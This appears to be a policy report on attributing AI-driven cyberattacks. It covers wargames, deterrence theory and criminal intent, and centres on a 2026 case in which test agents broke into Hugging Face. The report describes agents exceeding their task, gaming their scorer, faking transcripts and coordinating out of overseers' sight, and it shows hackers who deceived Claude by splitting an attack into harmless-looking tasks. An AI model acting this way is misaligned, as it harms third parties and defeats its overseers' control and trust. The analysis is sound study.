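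Each run had two turns. In the first, a huge cyberattack had hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, and 26 people had died in Los Angeles. Similar attacks were happening around the world. The organisers did not tell the players who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading around the world and had begun to take over factories, and nobody knew their goals.

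In all four runs, the players spent part of the first turn arguing about who had done it, because their advice depended on the answer:

| Suspected culprit | What the players wanted to do | Role of China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and pre-empt further Chinese moves, for example in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desired member |
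| A rogue AI | Lock down networks quickly to stop the agents from spreading | Essential partner |

The players considered these responses mutually exclusive, because the United States could hardly mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait while asking China for close cooperation against a rogue AI. But they found some steps that made sense whoever was guilty, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised. They also wanted a way to find out quickly who owned an AI agent and whether an attack was an accident.

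A victim who believed that an AI had acted on its own could plausibly cooperate with the perpetrator instead of retaliating. If China had ordered the attack and persuaded Washington that a rogue AI was responsible, it would have gained much more than a delay. American officials would have been asking for its help, and might have told its engineers which networks were damaged and how the defence was going. RAND did not test this, because no player represented a government that was lying, and in the second turn the organisers told everyone that the AI agents were out of control.

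The inference is also weaker for an ordinary cyberattack. The AI agents in the exercise threatened every country, so the United States and China had a common enemy. A single agent that stops the cranes in one port and then does nothing more creates little need for an alliance. Because the agents in the exercise had no known owner, the scenario is closer to an unknown-system claim. If China had said the agents were its own, the players would presumably have demanded the code and a way to shut them down.

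About 50 people took part in the four runs, roughly a third of them current or former government officials and the rest analysts. They had two hours, did not need to prepare, and knew that nobody had died. Their discussions are good evidence of how people with this background reason about the problem, but weaker evidence of what a president would do.

### Why one more suspect weakens deterrence

A perpetrator may benefit from rogue AIs even if nobody fully believes its excuse, because doubt alone can stop a victim from retaliating. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models this kind of doubt mathematically.

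The model has one defender and several potential attackers. At most one attacker, chosen at random, gets an opportunity to strike, and he decides whether to take it. An attack brings him some private benefit, but he loses a fixed amount, set at 1, if the defender retaliates against him.

The defender then receives a signal, which stands for everything investigators can discover, such as the servers the attack came from and the style of the code. The signal is noisy, so it may miss an attack, indicate one that never happened or point to the wrong attacker. The defender combines it with what she already believes about how often each suspect attacks to work out how likely each is to be guilty.

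The defender wants to punish only the guilty attacker. She gains a benefit *y* from retaliating, but loses 1 if she hits somebody innocent. If she thinks a suspect is guilty with probability *b*, her expected gain is *y* − (1 − *b*), so retaliating is worthwhile only when *b* is greater than 1 − *y*. In one of the paper's examples, *y* is one quarter, so the defender has to be more than 75% sure.

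Each attacker knows all this. He compares the benefit of an attack with the amount by which attacking would raise his risk of retaliation.

Suppose one attacker becomes more aggressive. Whenever the defender detects an attack, she suspects him more than before and everyone else less. The others are then less likely to suffer retaliation for their own attacks. Baliga and colleagues prove that none of them will attack less, and in general they will attack more, even if the attackers don't cooperate. Baliga and colleagues see this reasoning in Russia's attack on the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics. According to American officials, the GRU used North Korean internet addresses, and North Korea was already a natural suspect because of its earlier hacking.

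Two things stop the attacks from multiplying without limit. Suspicion depends on each attacker's share of the attacks, so if all of them doubled their attacks, none would look less guilty. The most aggressive attacker also suffers the most retaliation, which discourages further attacks.

Retaliation would not deter a rogue AI, which has no territory to bomb or bank accounts to freeze. If nobody can find its operator, there is nobody else to punish. Every attacker in Baliga and colleagues' model can suffer retaliation, so the model does not cover such a suspect. The extension below is not theirs, and its numbers are invented.

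Suppose a victim suffers ten attacks of a certain kind in a year and knows from long experience that one hostile state usually causes eight of them. The attacks look alike, so the victim can only use this record to judge who caused a new one. It will retaliate against the state if it is at least 75% confident that the state is responsible. Since the state causes 80% of the attacks, the victim retaliates. The next year, rogue AIs cause two more attacks that look just like the others. The state still causes eight, but that is now only 67% of the twelve attacks, so the victim does not retaliate.

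| | Hostile state | Other human attackers | Rogue AIs | State's share | Does the victim retaliate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 8 | 2 | 0 | 80% | Yes |
| Two AI attacks added | 8 | 2 | 2 | 67% | No |
| State attacks more | 11 | 2 | 2 | 73% | No |
| State attacks more still | 13 | 2 | 2 | 76% | Yes |

The state can use this protection even though it did nothing to create it. Before the AI attacks, the state could have carried out only five attacks a year without reaching the victim's threshold. Now it can carry out 11. At a threshold of 75%, each attack by someone else allows the state up to three more. The other human attackers would also have less to fear, and if they attacked more often, the state could too.

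A cautious victim makes this worse. If it required 90% confidence before blaming the state, each attack by someone else would provide cover for up to nine attacks by the state.

An example in the paper shows how a small loss of clarity can make deterrence collapse. Iran faces possible attacks from Israel and Saudi Arabia, and retaliates when it is more than 75% sure who is responsible. At first it misses a third of Israel's attacks. When it detects an attack that looks Israeli, it is 76% sure that Israel is responsible, so it retaliates. Iran then improves its detection and notices every Israeli attack, but the newly detected ones look Saudi. Iran is no longer sure enough about attacks that look Saudi to retaliate for them, so Saudi Arabia starts attacking at every opportunity. Some of those attacks look Israeli, which reduces Iran's confidence about Israel to 67%. Iran then stops retaliating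 altogether, and both countries attack whenever they can.

Something similar could happen to a victim that gets better at finding AI agents in its networks without getting better at finding out who sent them. A related case occurred in 1998, when the US Defense Department found intruders in its computers while the United States was preparing for possible military action in Iraq. Investigators first blamed Iraq, but the intruders were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. Baliga and colleagues argue that if such mistakes make the United States unwilling to respond to a real Iraqi attack, it would be better off not noticing independent hackers at all. In the invented example above, a victim that had missed the two AI attacks would still have been 80% sure about the state.

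This calculation leaves out the state's denial. A guilty state and an innocent one would both deny ordering an attack, so a careful victim should learn little from it. The two real AI attacks changed the victim's mind, and would have done so even if the state had said nothing. Falsely blaming an AI therefore depends on real AI attacks that resemble the state's own. If investigators can tell the two kinds of attack apart, the AI attacks don't make the state's excuse more believable.

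A guilty state has a reason to make its attacks look like accidents. Baliga and colleagues find that an attacker who wants to pose as somebody else will, other things being equal, choose a suspect who attacks often and whose attacks are easy to detect and identify. Rogue AIs will fit that description if AI break-ins become common and develop a recognisable style.

The model leaves out much of what matters in a real crisis, including the need to persuade allies and the fear of war. It assumes that the defender would want to retaliate if she knew who was guilty.

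### What the excuse costs

When a state claims that its own AI system acted without orders, it is like a defendant pleading guilty to a lesser charge. The state admits carelessness and hopes to pay compensation instead of facing sanctions or a military strike. This may be a better outcome for a state that would otherwise be blamed for a deliberate attack.

How much a state gains by blaming its own AI depends on what it commits itself to by admitting that it deployed the system. Malik and colleagues propose that deploying an autonomous cyber weapon should be enough to make a state responsible under international law. Investigators would need a record showing which unit or commander set up and activated the system, but not an order for the particular harm. States have not agreed to this proposal.

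Carelessness is also becoming harder to excuse. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) draws on agency law to argue that a user who hands authority to an autonomous system remains responsible for what it might foreseeably do. The incidents of summer 2026 made it easier to believe that an AI had escaped from a test network, but they also made such an escape foreseeable. An operator who now blames an escaped AI will have to explain why the operator didn't take more care.

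The excuse also gets weaker each time a state uses it. Suppose that an agent escapes from a laboratory and is equally likely to end up in any of ten countries. One accident that hits the state's main rival is weak evidence of intent, since chance alone would produce it one time in ten. Three accidents that all hit the rival would happen by chance one time in a thousand. Real agents don't choose their targets at random, and the same fault in a test network could lead to the same port twice by accident. But an honest operator would fix the fault after the first accident. If the state leaves it alone while its rival's ports keep failing, it has in effect approved of the harm.

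Even a single accident will look suspicious if it suits the state well enough. In the port case, the two governments had been quarrelling for months when the cranes failed, and the agent's software doesn't change who had a reason to want them to fail. American analysts inferred the crown prince's role in Khashoggi's killing without publishing any order from him, and they could reason about a convenient AI accident in the same way.

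A perpetrator that blames its own AI system may also frighten the victim into acting. The RAND players said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards preventive steps, even disruptive ones, and more aggressive responses. A government that says it has lost control of an agent implies that the agent may attack again. The victim might respond by cutting its connections to the neighbouring country or attacking the laboratory's computers, without accusing anyone of ordering the first attack.

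Finally, a state that attacks a rival to intimidate it needs an excuse that the rival's officials can repeat in public but privately doubt. If the port's government believes that the cranes failed because of a bad test, it will not make concessions in the dispute. A state that only wants to steal documents, or to do damage before a war, would prefer a story that everyone accepts.

### How the excuse could help criminals

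A criminal only needs to create reasonable doubt about what he intended, not to influence a foreign government. Aaron Caffrey did this by blaming a Trojan that nobody could find. A defendant who blames an AI agent may be in a stronger position, because prosecutors will probably have found the agent themselves, and the argument in court will be about what he told it to do.

The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to knowingly access a computer without authorisation. Suppose a man tells his AI agent to collect sales leads, and it breaks into a competitor's customer database. Prosecutors can show that the agent got in, and perhaps that it looked for a password and used it, but they still have to show that the man acted knowingly. Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, told Tucker that an agent "may intentionally be doing something",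 but that prosecutors may not be able to attribute that intention to the company that runs it.

The defendant can't pass his guilt to the machine, because a machine can't be guilty. The headline of Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) summarized a federal appeals court's ruling as meaning that an AI agent can't violate hacking law but its user might. So if the defendant lacked the necessary intent, it's possible that nobody had it. Just Security calls this an accountability gap, with real victims and real damage "but no obvious person to punish". It argues that AI's unpredictability may protect developers wherever the law requires proof that they acted knowingly or wilfully. It is also difficult to prove that they deliberately helped someone else commit a crime, because the same tools have so many legitimate uses.

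Lawyers have not settled how far this protection goes. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, asked whether a company could be liable under the hacking law when the intruder was an autonomous agent. Two months later Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, reported that existing laws might not give a clear answer. Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* ("scienter" is the legal term for guilty knowledge) predicts that courts will have trouble deciding when the person behind a misbehaving agent is criminally liable, and urges legislatures to address this before cases arrive.

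The FBI's public position would help a defendant who could plausibly blame an AI. At a congressional hearing in September 2026, its director, Kash Patel, said that the bureau needed to pursue people who had created rogue models "with the intention to commit a criminal act". A gang that had built an agent for extortion would fit that description, but one that had given an ordinary commercial agent a vague instruction could say that it did not.

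Most of this debate concerns AI companies that disclosed their own accidents. They had no apparent wish to break into anyone's systems, and they published detailed accounts of what had happened. A criminal would have much more to explain. An agent might break into a hospital by accident, but its operator would still have to explain why they collected a ransom and didn't return it. The excuse is therefore likely to work better for someone accused only of an intrusion or of causing damage than for someone who profited from it.

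Prosecutors can also look at what the defendant did after he found out. If he noticed in March that his agent was stealing passwords and let it run until June, he can at best blame the agent for what it did before he noticed. A gang that wanted to use the excuse would have to give its agent vague orders, avoid looking at the results and still find a way to make money from them.

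## What happened when AI agents attacked outside systems without orders in 2026?

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in breaking into Hugging Face. OpenAI then made an own-system claim, saying that its models had done it without anyone telling them to. The evidence for this claim is unusually good because Hugging Face kept its own logs and OpenAI let outside researchers read the agents' records. Anthropic, Meta and Google made similar admissions over the next two months.

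### From a test to an admission

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 puzzles that measures how well a model can hack. In most puzzles, an agent is told about a flaw in a program and has to exploit it to obtain a hidden piece of text. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. It had also switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its products, to measure the models' full ability. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

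The July tests followed two months of warnings. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents in training started leaving messages for one another on an internal server in May, and by May 26 some had found a way onto the internet. An internal team noticed both the messages and the internet access. On June 27 a security alert led staff to a hacking test in which agents were probing the network, and on-call staff decided they didn't need to stop it. On July 5 staff discovered that agents had taken administrator control of the server. The staff rebuilt the server, and the tests resumed on July 7.

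| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 8 | Agents reach the public internet again and set up a new message board |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces that an AI agent system of unknown origin has attacked it |
| July 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| July 19 | An alarm about OpenAI's own systems leads its staff to stop the tests |
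| July 20 | The two companies compare evidence and realise that they are investigating the same agents |
| July 21 | OpenAI publicly admits that its models were responsible |

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had tampered with the models and datasets it hosts for the public.

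### The days when nobody knew whose AI it was

Hugging Face detected the intrusion early in the week of July 13. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published that Thursday, said that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the attack from start to finish. The company used its own AI agents to analyse the more than 17,000 recorded events. Leading commercial models refused to help because their safety filters couldn't distinguish a victim studying an attack from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to a Chinese open-weight model, which anyone can download, and ran it on its own computers.

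Hugging Face could reconstruct from the logs what the agents had done, and could see that their software resembled a tool for security research. But it didn't know which AI model was making the decisions. It suggested that somebody might have tricked a commercial model into ignoring its safety rules, or might be using an open-weight model without any. Both guesses assumed a person with bad intentions, when in fact a company had lost control of its own model during a test. Klonick (2026) writes in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* that Hugging Face suspected a leading AI company because the attack was so sophisticated, but the announcement of July 16 doesn't mention this suspicion.

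The word "autonomous" described how the attack ran but didn't identify who started it. A criminal who typed one instruction and left the agent running for the weekend could have produced a similar log. Hugging Face wrote of an "attacker" and an "adversary". According to The Decoder, it contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its models were responsible. On July 20, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) presented the case as a sign that hackers were moving from AI-assisted to AI-led attacks.

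OpenAI also didn't know that the agents were its own. It contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as a worried customer. If Hugging Face had asked whether the agents belonged to OpenAI, the company could have said no in good faith. An unknown-system claim can therefore be false even when the speaker isn't lying.

OpenAI discovered its role in the attack on Hugging Face while investigating a breach of its own infrastructure. On July 19 agents broke further into OpenAI's systems and set off an alarm. While tracing their activity, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company, and they warned Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them after it was attacked. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its evidence from the attack. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental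 attack*, called this exchange the best detail of the story.

If the agents had stopped on July 13, that alarm might never have gone off. Hugging Face would then have had to recognise the server name and ask about it, or wait for OpenAI to notice something else.

During those days of uncertainty, any suspect, such as a hostile state or a criminal gang, could have said that an AI had attacked Hugging Face and that the AI wasn't theirs. Hugging Face's own announcement would have supported the first claim. The company called the police and waited, but a government in the middle of a crisis might have retaliated against somebody before July 20.

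### How investigators learned that no human had ordered it

The victim's logs couldn't show whether anyone had ordered the attack. For that, somebody had to read the agents' instructions.

OpenAI gave access to three outside researchers, two from METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to keep such systems under control. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment from it. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found in about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. The transcripts included each agent's chain of thought, the text that a model writes while working through a problem.

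All or nearly all of the agents in the attack started with ExploitGym puzzles. They were instructed to use only the named flaw and warned that any other method would fail. Agents that joined the message board then received requests and assignments from other agents, which is how most of them came to attack Hugging Face.

The transcripts also show that the agents went to Hugging Face to look for clues about how the program that would score their answers worked, not to harm the company. Of the 898 puzzles, 198 had never been solved by any model, and OpenAI calculated that these made up 93% of the puzzles discussed on the message board. Agents with impossible puzzles looked for ways to cheat the scoring program. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the hidden text without solving anything, but they believed that the program would also read their transcripts and disqualify them.

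Wijk and colleagues, the outside researchers, concluded that the agents were motivated more by learning how to fool the scorer than by stealing the answers, since many were already confident that their puzzles had no legitimate answer. OpenAI and most journalists had described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers. An operator can be right that nobody gave an order and still partly misunderstand why its system acted.

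The agents had an extensive system of command and control, which they ran themselves, and someone who intercepted their messages could easily have mistaken the agents for a disciplined hacking group. One agent coordinated hundreds of others and sent about a tenth of all the assignments while it was active. Others worked as recruiters and, when agents had little time left, pressed them to sacrifice their own puzzles for everyone else's benefit.

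At least a fifth of the agents also showed interest in tampering with their transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts contained faked entries, all of them small tests as far as the researchers could tell. Investigators usually take altered logs as a sign that a person has something to hide. But in the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents' written reasoning was always about fooling the automated scorer.

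Each of the three accounts rests on different evidence:

| Account | What its authors could see | What they could not see |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | The agents' actions inside its own network | The model, its operator and its instructions |
| OpenAI | Instructions, transcripts, training history and its own network | Most of what happened inside Hugging Face, except through the agents' records and the victim's help |
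| Wijk and colleagues | Transcripts and messages that OpenAI supplied, mostly from July 7 to 13 | OpenAI's infrastructure, the research model itself, and the earlier incidents in training |

OpenAI had the most information about the attack and the strongest interest in the result. It paid the security company CrowdStrike to check its main findings. It agreed with Wijk and colleagues on the questions they would answer, but it set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. The researchers said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. There was far too much material for three people to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read most of it. They could not rule out that it had misled them.

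These weaknesses affect the explanation of the agents' behaviour more than the finding that no human had ordered the attack. A secret order could in principle be in records that OpenAI never handed over. But the researchers traced a random sample of 100 messages back to their senders and estimated that they had transcripts from the agents behind well over 95% of the activity on the board. A false story would have to match all those transcripts, many millions of words or word fragments long, as well as Hugging Face's logs.

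OpenAI's reaction suggests that it would not have approved of the attack either. Its staff began stopping the tests less than six hours after the alarm on July 19, and on July 25 it halted all training and use of the research model. The case therefore fits the definition of a rogue AI.

### Whether a model without intent can go rogue

Several critics reject the word "rogue" because they think it implies a mind. The computer scientist Cal Newport points out that a language model only produces text, which a control program called a harness turns into actions. In his account, OpenAI gave a hacking task to a harness and a model without the usual guardrails, the model produced an odd but rational plan, and the harness carried it out. He considers it nonsensical to attribute malicious intent to such a system. He also argues that systems in ExploitGym are meant to get around network restrictions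 and into servers.

Other scientists agree. The neuroscientist Anil Seth compared agents to water finding its way down a slope, according to Axios' *Making sense of anthropomorphic AI* (2026). Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, says the company's framing attributes autonomy or intent to models that don't have it. The cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward told Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* that the agent "was asked to do something, and it did it".

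OpenAI had asked the agents to attack particular programs on an isolated network, using particular flaws. Hugging Face was outside that order, and the agents' instructions ruled out the shortcut they were looking for. These facts count against Woodward's version, in which the agents did what OpenAI asked. If that version were right, OpenAI's statement would be an admission of an error made under orders, like a commander admitting that a worm had spread beyond its target. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that hacking another company was "definitely on the list of not okay" ways to finish the task. He accepts "rogue" as a description of behaviour far beyond what OpenAI intended, without claiming that the model had developed malicious goals.

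The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) uses "rogue" in a similar way, counting the case as an early example because no human knew of or approved the agents' access to Hugging Face. It adds that the agents never copied themselves out of OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI lost control over what the models did but not over where they ran.

Another reply is that human terms are useful even if the agents aren't conscious. In *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*, Goedecke argues that we can better predict what agents will do if we treat them as human-like. The message board gives this some support. Someone who expected the agents to behave like students facing an impossible exam would have guessed that they might share answers and try to deceive the examiner. That behavior would be hard to predict by comparing the agents to water running downhill.

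Newport wrote in July, before OpenAI and the outside researchers published their reports. His description of one harness executing one plan doesn't match those reports, which describe hundreds of agents. Wijk and colleagues also write that agents realised the attack was out of scope and unethical, and joined in anyway. Seth and Newport could answer that a sentence about ethics in a chain of thought is just more text. But investigators can decide whether a human ordered an attack without settling whether such text reflects real understanding, and this report's definition of a rogue AI doesn't depend on that either.

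Newport's claim that OpenAI should have expected trouble is better supported. The ExploitGym paper had already reported that agents often succeeded by using a flaw other than the one they were given. Newport also cites the Financial Times, which reported that OpenAI had received warnings about a "breakaway hacking incident" and that its staff were unsurprised when one occurred.

### Whether the word shifts blame from the company

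Klonick, a law professor writing for Lawfare, accepts that the models broke into Hugging Face but objects to how OpenAI told the story. OpenAI described models so capable and determined that they forced their way out. In her view, it should have said that it had disabled its own safeguards and misconfigured its own test. She thinks the evidence shows ordinary firms cutting corners.

Johannes Klingebiel, a media researcher, told Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that the companies seemed to be blaming the model instead of admitting a mistake in an experiment. Khlaaf also thinks that talk of a model's intent helps OpenAI escape responsibility. Fortune (2026) called this "accountability laundering", a phrase from the AI researcher Kate Crawford.

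The argument intensified after the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel retold the story as the rise and fall of three AI "civilizations". The economist Christian Catalini objected that this hid the real cause, which was how OpenAI had trained its models. According to *The rise of AI ‘civilizations’ and the fall of corporate responsibility*, the choice of words in this dispute can shift responsibility from a company to the AI it built.

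OpenAI's own findings support Catalini. Its staff found that training had rewarded some forms of cheating. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied the answer and received a reward, which made it more likely to cheat in similar ways again. Such behaviour became more common over the training runs that led to the July attack. OpenAI had unintentionally taught a model to look for forbidden shortcuts, although nobody there had asked for one that broke into other companies.

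The best-known reply was *A big week for AI denialism*, in the technology newsletter Platformer, whose columnist discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic. It concedes that describing models as if they had values and intentions can excuse the people who built them. But it argues that a company can be responsible for its models without fully controlling them, and that the Hugging Face attack was an example. OpenAI had left its models largely unattended for days, and the models had gone to great lengths to achieve their objectives.

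This answers the objection that a careless operator can't have a rogue AI, but it doesn't really answer Klonick's worry about what people will leave out once they hear the word "rogue". OpenAI's August technical report gives her some further evidence. In it, OpenAI describes the warnings in detail and admits that, with hindsight, some of them could have led to an earlier response. But OpenAI leaves the June 27 decision to let a test continue out of its explanation for the models' misbehaviour, where it calls the incident a "rare and unexpected confluence" of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents.

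A foreign ministry could also say "our agent went rogue." It may be true that nobody ordered the attack, but this explanation may discourage people from asking who left the agent connected to the internet.

### How much the admission cost OpenAI

People tend to believe a statement that harms the speaker. OpenAI's statement had two parts, and only one of them was clearly harmful.

OpenAI exposed itself to lawsuits, police inquiries and angry customers by admitting that the agents were its own. Jake Williams, a security expert whom Klonick quotes, asked why any business would trust OpenAI with sensitive data if this was a failure in its testing laboratory. OpenAI also had to stop using one of its most capable models. However, it may not have had much choice about the admission, because by July 20 Hugging Face had the name of an OpenAI server in its files, and a denial might soon have been disproved.

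OpenAI had an interest in saying that nobody had ordered the attack, because the alternative was that somebody at the company had deliberately hacked a business partner. Its denial of an order therefore needed the transcripts to support it, while its admission of ownership was believable by itself.

Klonick thinks the admission also worked as an advertisement, because customers learned from it that OpenAI's models could hack a real company by accident. She notes that OpenAI was preparing to go public and that Hugging Face joined a programme giving it access to OpenAI's defensive tools. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, called it "quite mind-blowing" that the models had done all this on their own. In its August report, OpenAI reassured customers that the models were far less likely to attack outside infrastructure with the settings it uses in its products.

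Klonick doesn't claim that OpenAI staged the attack, and Platformer calls that theory ridiculous. Platformer points out that OpenAI lost control of its models, didn't notice for several days, and ended up with law enforcement involved. It also doubts that any benefit to OpenAI from looking powerful could outweigh the damage from a model nobody could control.

The publicity still matters to anyone using OpenAI as a model for judging other operators, because a company that sells AI can gain from admitting that its product was alarmingly good at hacking. A government has no product to sell, although it might like its rivals to know that it has such a weapon.

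OpenAI also became more open under pressure. Its first post gave only a basic overview, and AI executives demanded more, according to Fortune (2026). It then presented its findings at a security conference on August 5 and published its long technical report on August 26, the same day the outside researchers published. Platformer noted that American law did not require it to publish that much.

### The Australian, Anthropic, Meta and Google cases

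*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026, but the Australian government did not learn of it until September. By then, OpenAI had already published its report on Hugging Face. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

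Anthropic disclosed four break-ins between July 30 and September 9. It had told its Claude models that they were working in a simulation, but a mistake in the setup had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. One of them uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in these cases, unlike at OpenAI, where transcripts were faked.

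*What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes a separate case in which a Claude agent manipulated people during a test that Britain's AI Security Institute had permitted. The paper emphasises that no one had specifically authorised the models' actions in the incidents it examined.

CNN reported Meta's case in August, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. CultureAI, a security vendor, says neither Anthropic nor Meta caught its own incidents as they happened. Those incidents came to light through a review of 141,000 past test runs and a warning from a testing partner.

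Hugging Face was unusual in that it detected the attack on its own and announced it before OpenAI, the operator, did. OpenAI admitted its role five days later, just one day after it connected the two investigations. After that admission, Anthropic reviewed its old tests and published what it found. The Australian government did not hear about a breach of its own system for about three months. Because Hugging Face had already announced the attack, OpenAI's speed in July doesn't show how it behaves when the victim hasn't gone public.

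Governments responded mainly by proposing controls on AI. The day after OpenAI's admission, two members of the US Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would make large AI companies report safety incidents and build ways to shut their systems down. Klonick thinks the shutdown requirement responds to OpenAI's story about powerful machines, and that supervising how companies test them is more urgent. Germany's digital minister said the case strengthened the argument for European self-sufficiency in AI, according to The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind*. In Britain, more than 125 lawmakers backed a campaign to have superintelligence recognised as a security threat.

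None of these politicians accused a company of ordering an attack. They argued about carelessness, secrecy and dependence on American technology. But OpenAI and Hugging Face are business partners, and Australia is an American ally. No government has yet had to respond to the same admission from a rival state's laboratory.

### What honest operators looked like

An honest operator may know very little at first. For at least a week, OpenAI did not know that its models were attacking another company, and Anthropic found some of its cases only by searching old records. A state that takes several days to say whether an agent was its own may therefore not be inventing a story, though delay is harder to excuse once it knows.

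Honest explanations also changed. Anthropic abandoned its first account of why its models had acted, and OpenAI and the researchers it had invited gave different accounts of the agents' motive. Investigators used to catching human suspects in contradictions might treat these discrepancies as signs of guilt. But both companies stayed consistent about which systems had acted and said throughout that no one had ordered them to, while their understanding of the cause improved.

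The companies were all careless to some degree, so proof of carelessness doesn't disprove a claim that an AI acted alone. If anything, carelessness is to be expected when the claim is true, because an accidental escape is less likely at a company with strong safeguards and a clean safety record.

OpenAI's claim was convincing because outsiders could see its private records. They could read the original instructions and follow the agents from an impossible puzzle to the message board and then to Hugging Face. A military unit whose agent had escaped might have equally good records but refuse to show them, because they would also reveal its methods and intended targets. Its claim could then be much harder to believe than OpenAI's, even if it were just as true.

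### Whether a state or a criminal has used the excuse

In the published accounts of these incidents, no state blamed a rogue AI for an attack that others had attributed to that state, and no criminal suspect used that defence. All the own-system claims in these accounts came from AI companies describing accidents in their own tests. Hugging Face's announcement resembled an unknown-system claim, but Hugging Face was the victim.

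These accounts are limited evidence that nobody has tried it. They concern AI companies, so they probably wouldn't cover a private denial from one government to another or an argument in a minor criminal case. They are also recent, and prosecutions for hacking often take years.

The law doesn't currently recognise "AI did it" as an excuse, according to the lawyer Ilia Kolochenko, whose comments The Next Web repeated. Kolochenko expects the company that runs a security testing tool to be fully liable for the damage, even if another firm supplied the AI model, but that is mostly about who pays. If a criminal trial depended on intent, the defence could now use OpenAI's technical report to show the jury that agents do sometimes break into other people's computers without orders.

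## Can investigators tell an AI acting alone from one under orders?

OpenAI let outside researchers read the agents' instructions, so they could confirm that nobody had ordered the attack on Hugging Face. A government under suspicion will probably be less helpful. Investigators would then have to piece the answer together from records that companies, victims and intelligence agencies hold separately.

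| Evidence | Who usually holds it | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs | The company that hosts the AI model | Who operated the agent, and whether the operator ordered the attack |
| The agent's own logs | The operator | Which system acted, and on whose instructions |
| Payment and computing records | AI companies, cloud providers, banks | Who operated the agent |
| Contact with human controllers | The operator, messaging services, intelligence agencies | Who operated the agent, and who gave the order |
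| Choice of targets | The victims, and anyone who can compare their cases | Who sponsored the attack |
| Who benefits | Partly public, partly intelligence agencies | Who sponsored the attack |

### An ordered attack that an AI mostly carried out

The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 shows what several of these sources can reveal. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the company noticed in mid-September that hackers were using Claude Code, its programming agent, against about 30 organisations. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and the hackers broke into a handful of them. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. It estimated from the pace and volume of the AI's requests, at times several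 per second, that the AI had done 80–90% of the tactical work.

People chose every target. Claude then scouted the target's network and stopped for approval before it broke in. People also authorised the use of stolen passwords to get further into a network, and decided which data to take. In one sequence Anthropic describes, Claude worked for one to four hours and a human for two to ten minutes. Anthropic estimated that each hacking campaign needed a human to make perhaps four to six critical decisions.

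Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that people had built the software framework that ran Claude, and that this was the hardest part of the operation. The people involved had reason to keep checking Claude's work, because it sometimes reported useless passwords.

The 80–90% figure measures how much of the work the AI did, not who controlled it. If the hackers had only entered the names of 30 targets and left the rest to the AI, its share of the work would have been close to 100%, but they would still have directed the attack. In the Hugging Face case, the AI's share was also close to 100%, and nobody had ordered the attack.

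Hackers have since automated more of the work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents monitored whether security products could detect its malware and rebuilt the malware if so. In the group's phishing operations, the human mainly stepped in to refine the agents' written instructions. In most of the report's hacking operations, an AI carried out or coordinated the attack, while humans still set the targets and reviewed what it stole. As people intervene less often, they leave fewer traces for investigators, but they are just as responsible for the orders they give.

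### What the AI company can see

Anthropic could read what the hackers typed, so it knew that people had chosen the targets. But the hackers had falsely told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences, and they had divided the attack into tasks that each looked harmless. An investigator who saw only one of those tasks might have taken it for an honest security test. The company had to look at the whole campaign to recognise it as espionage.

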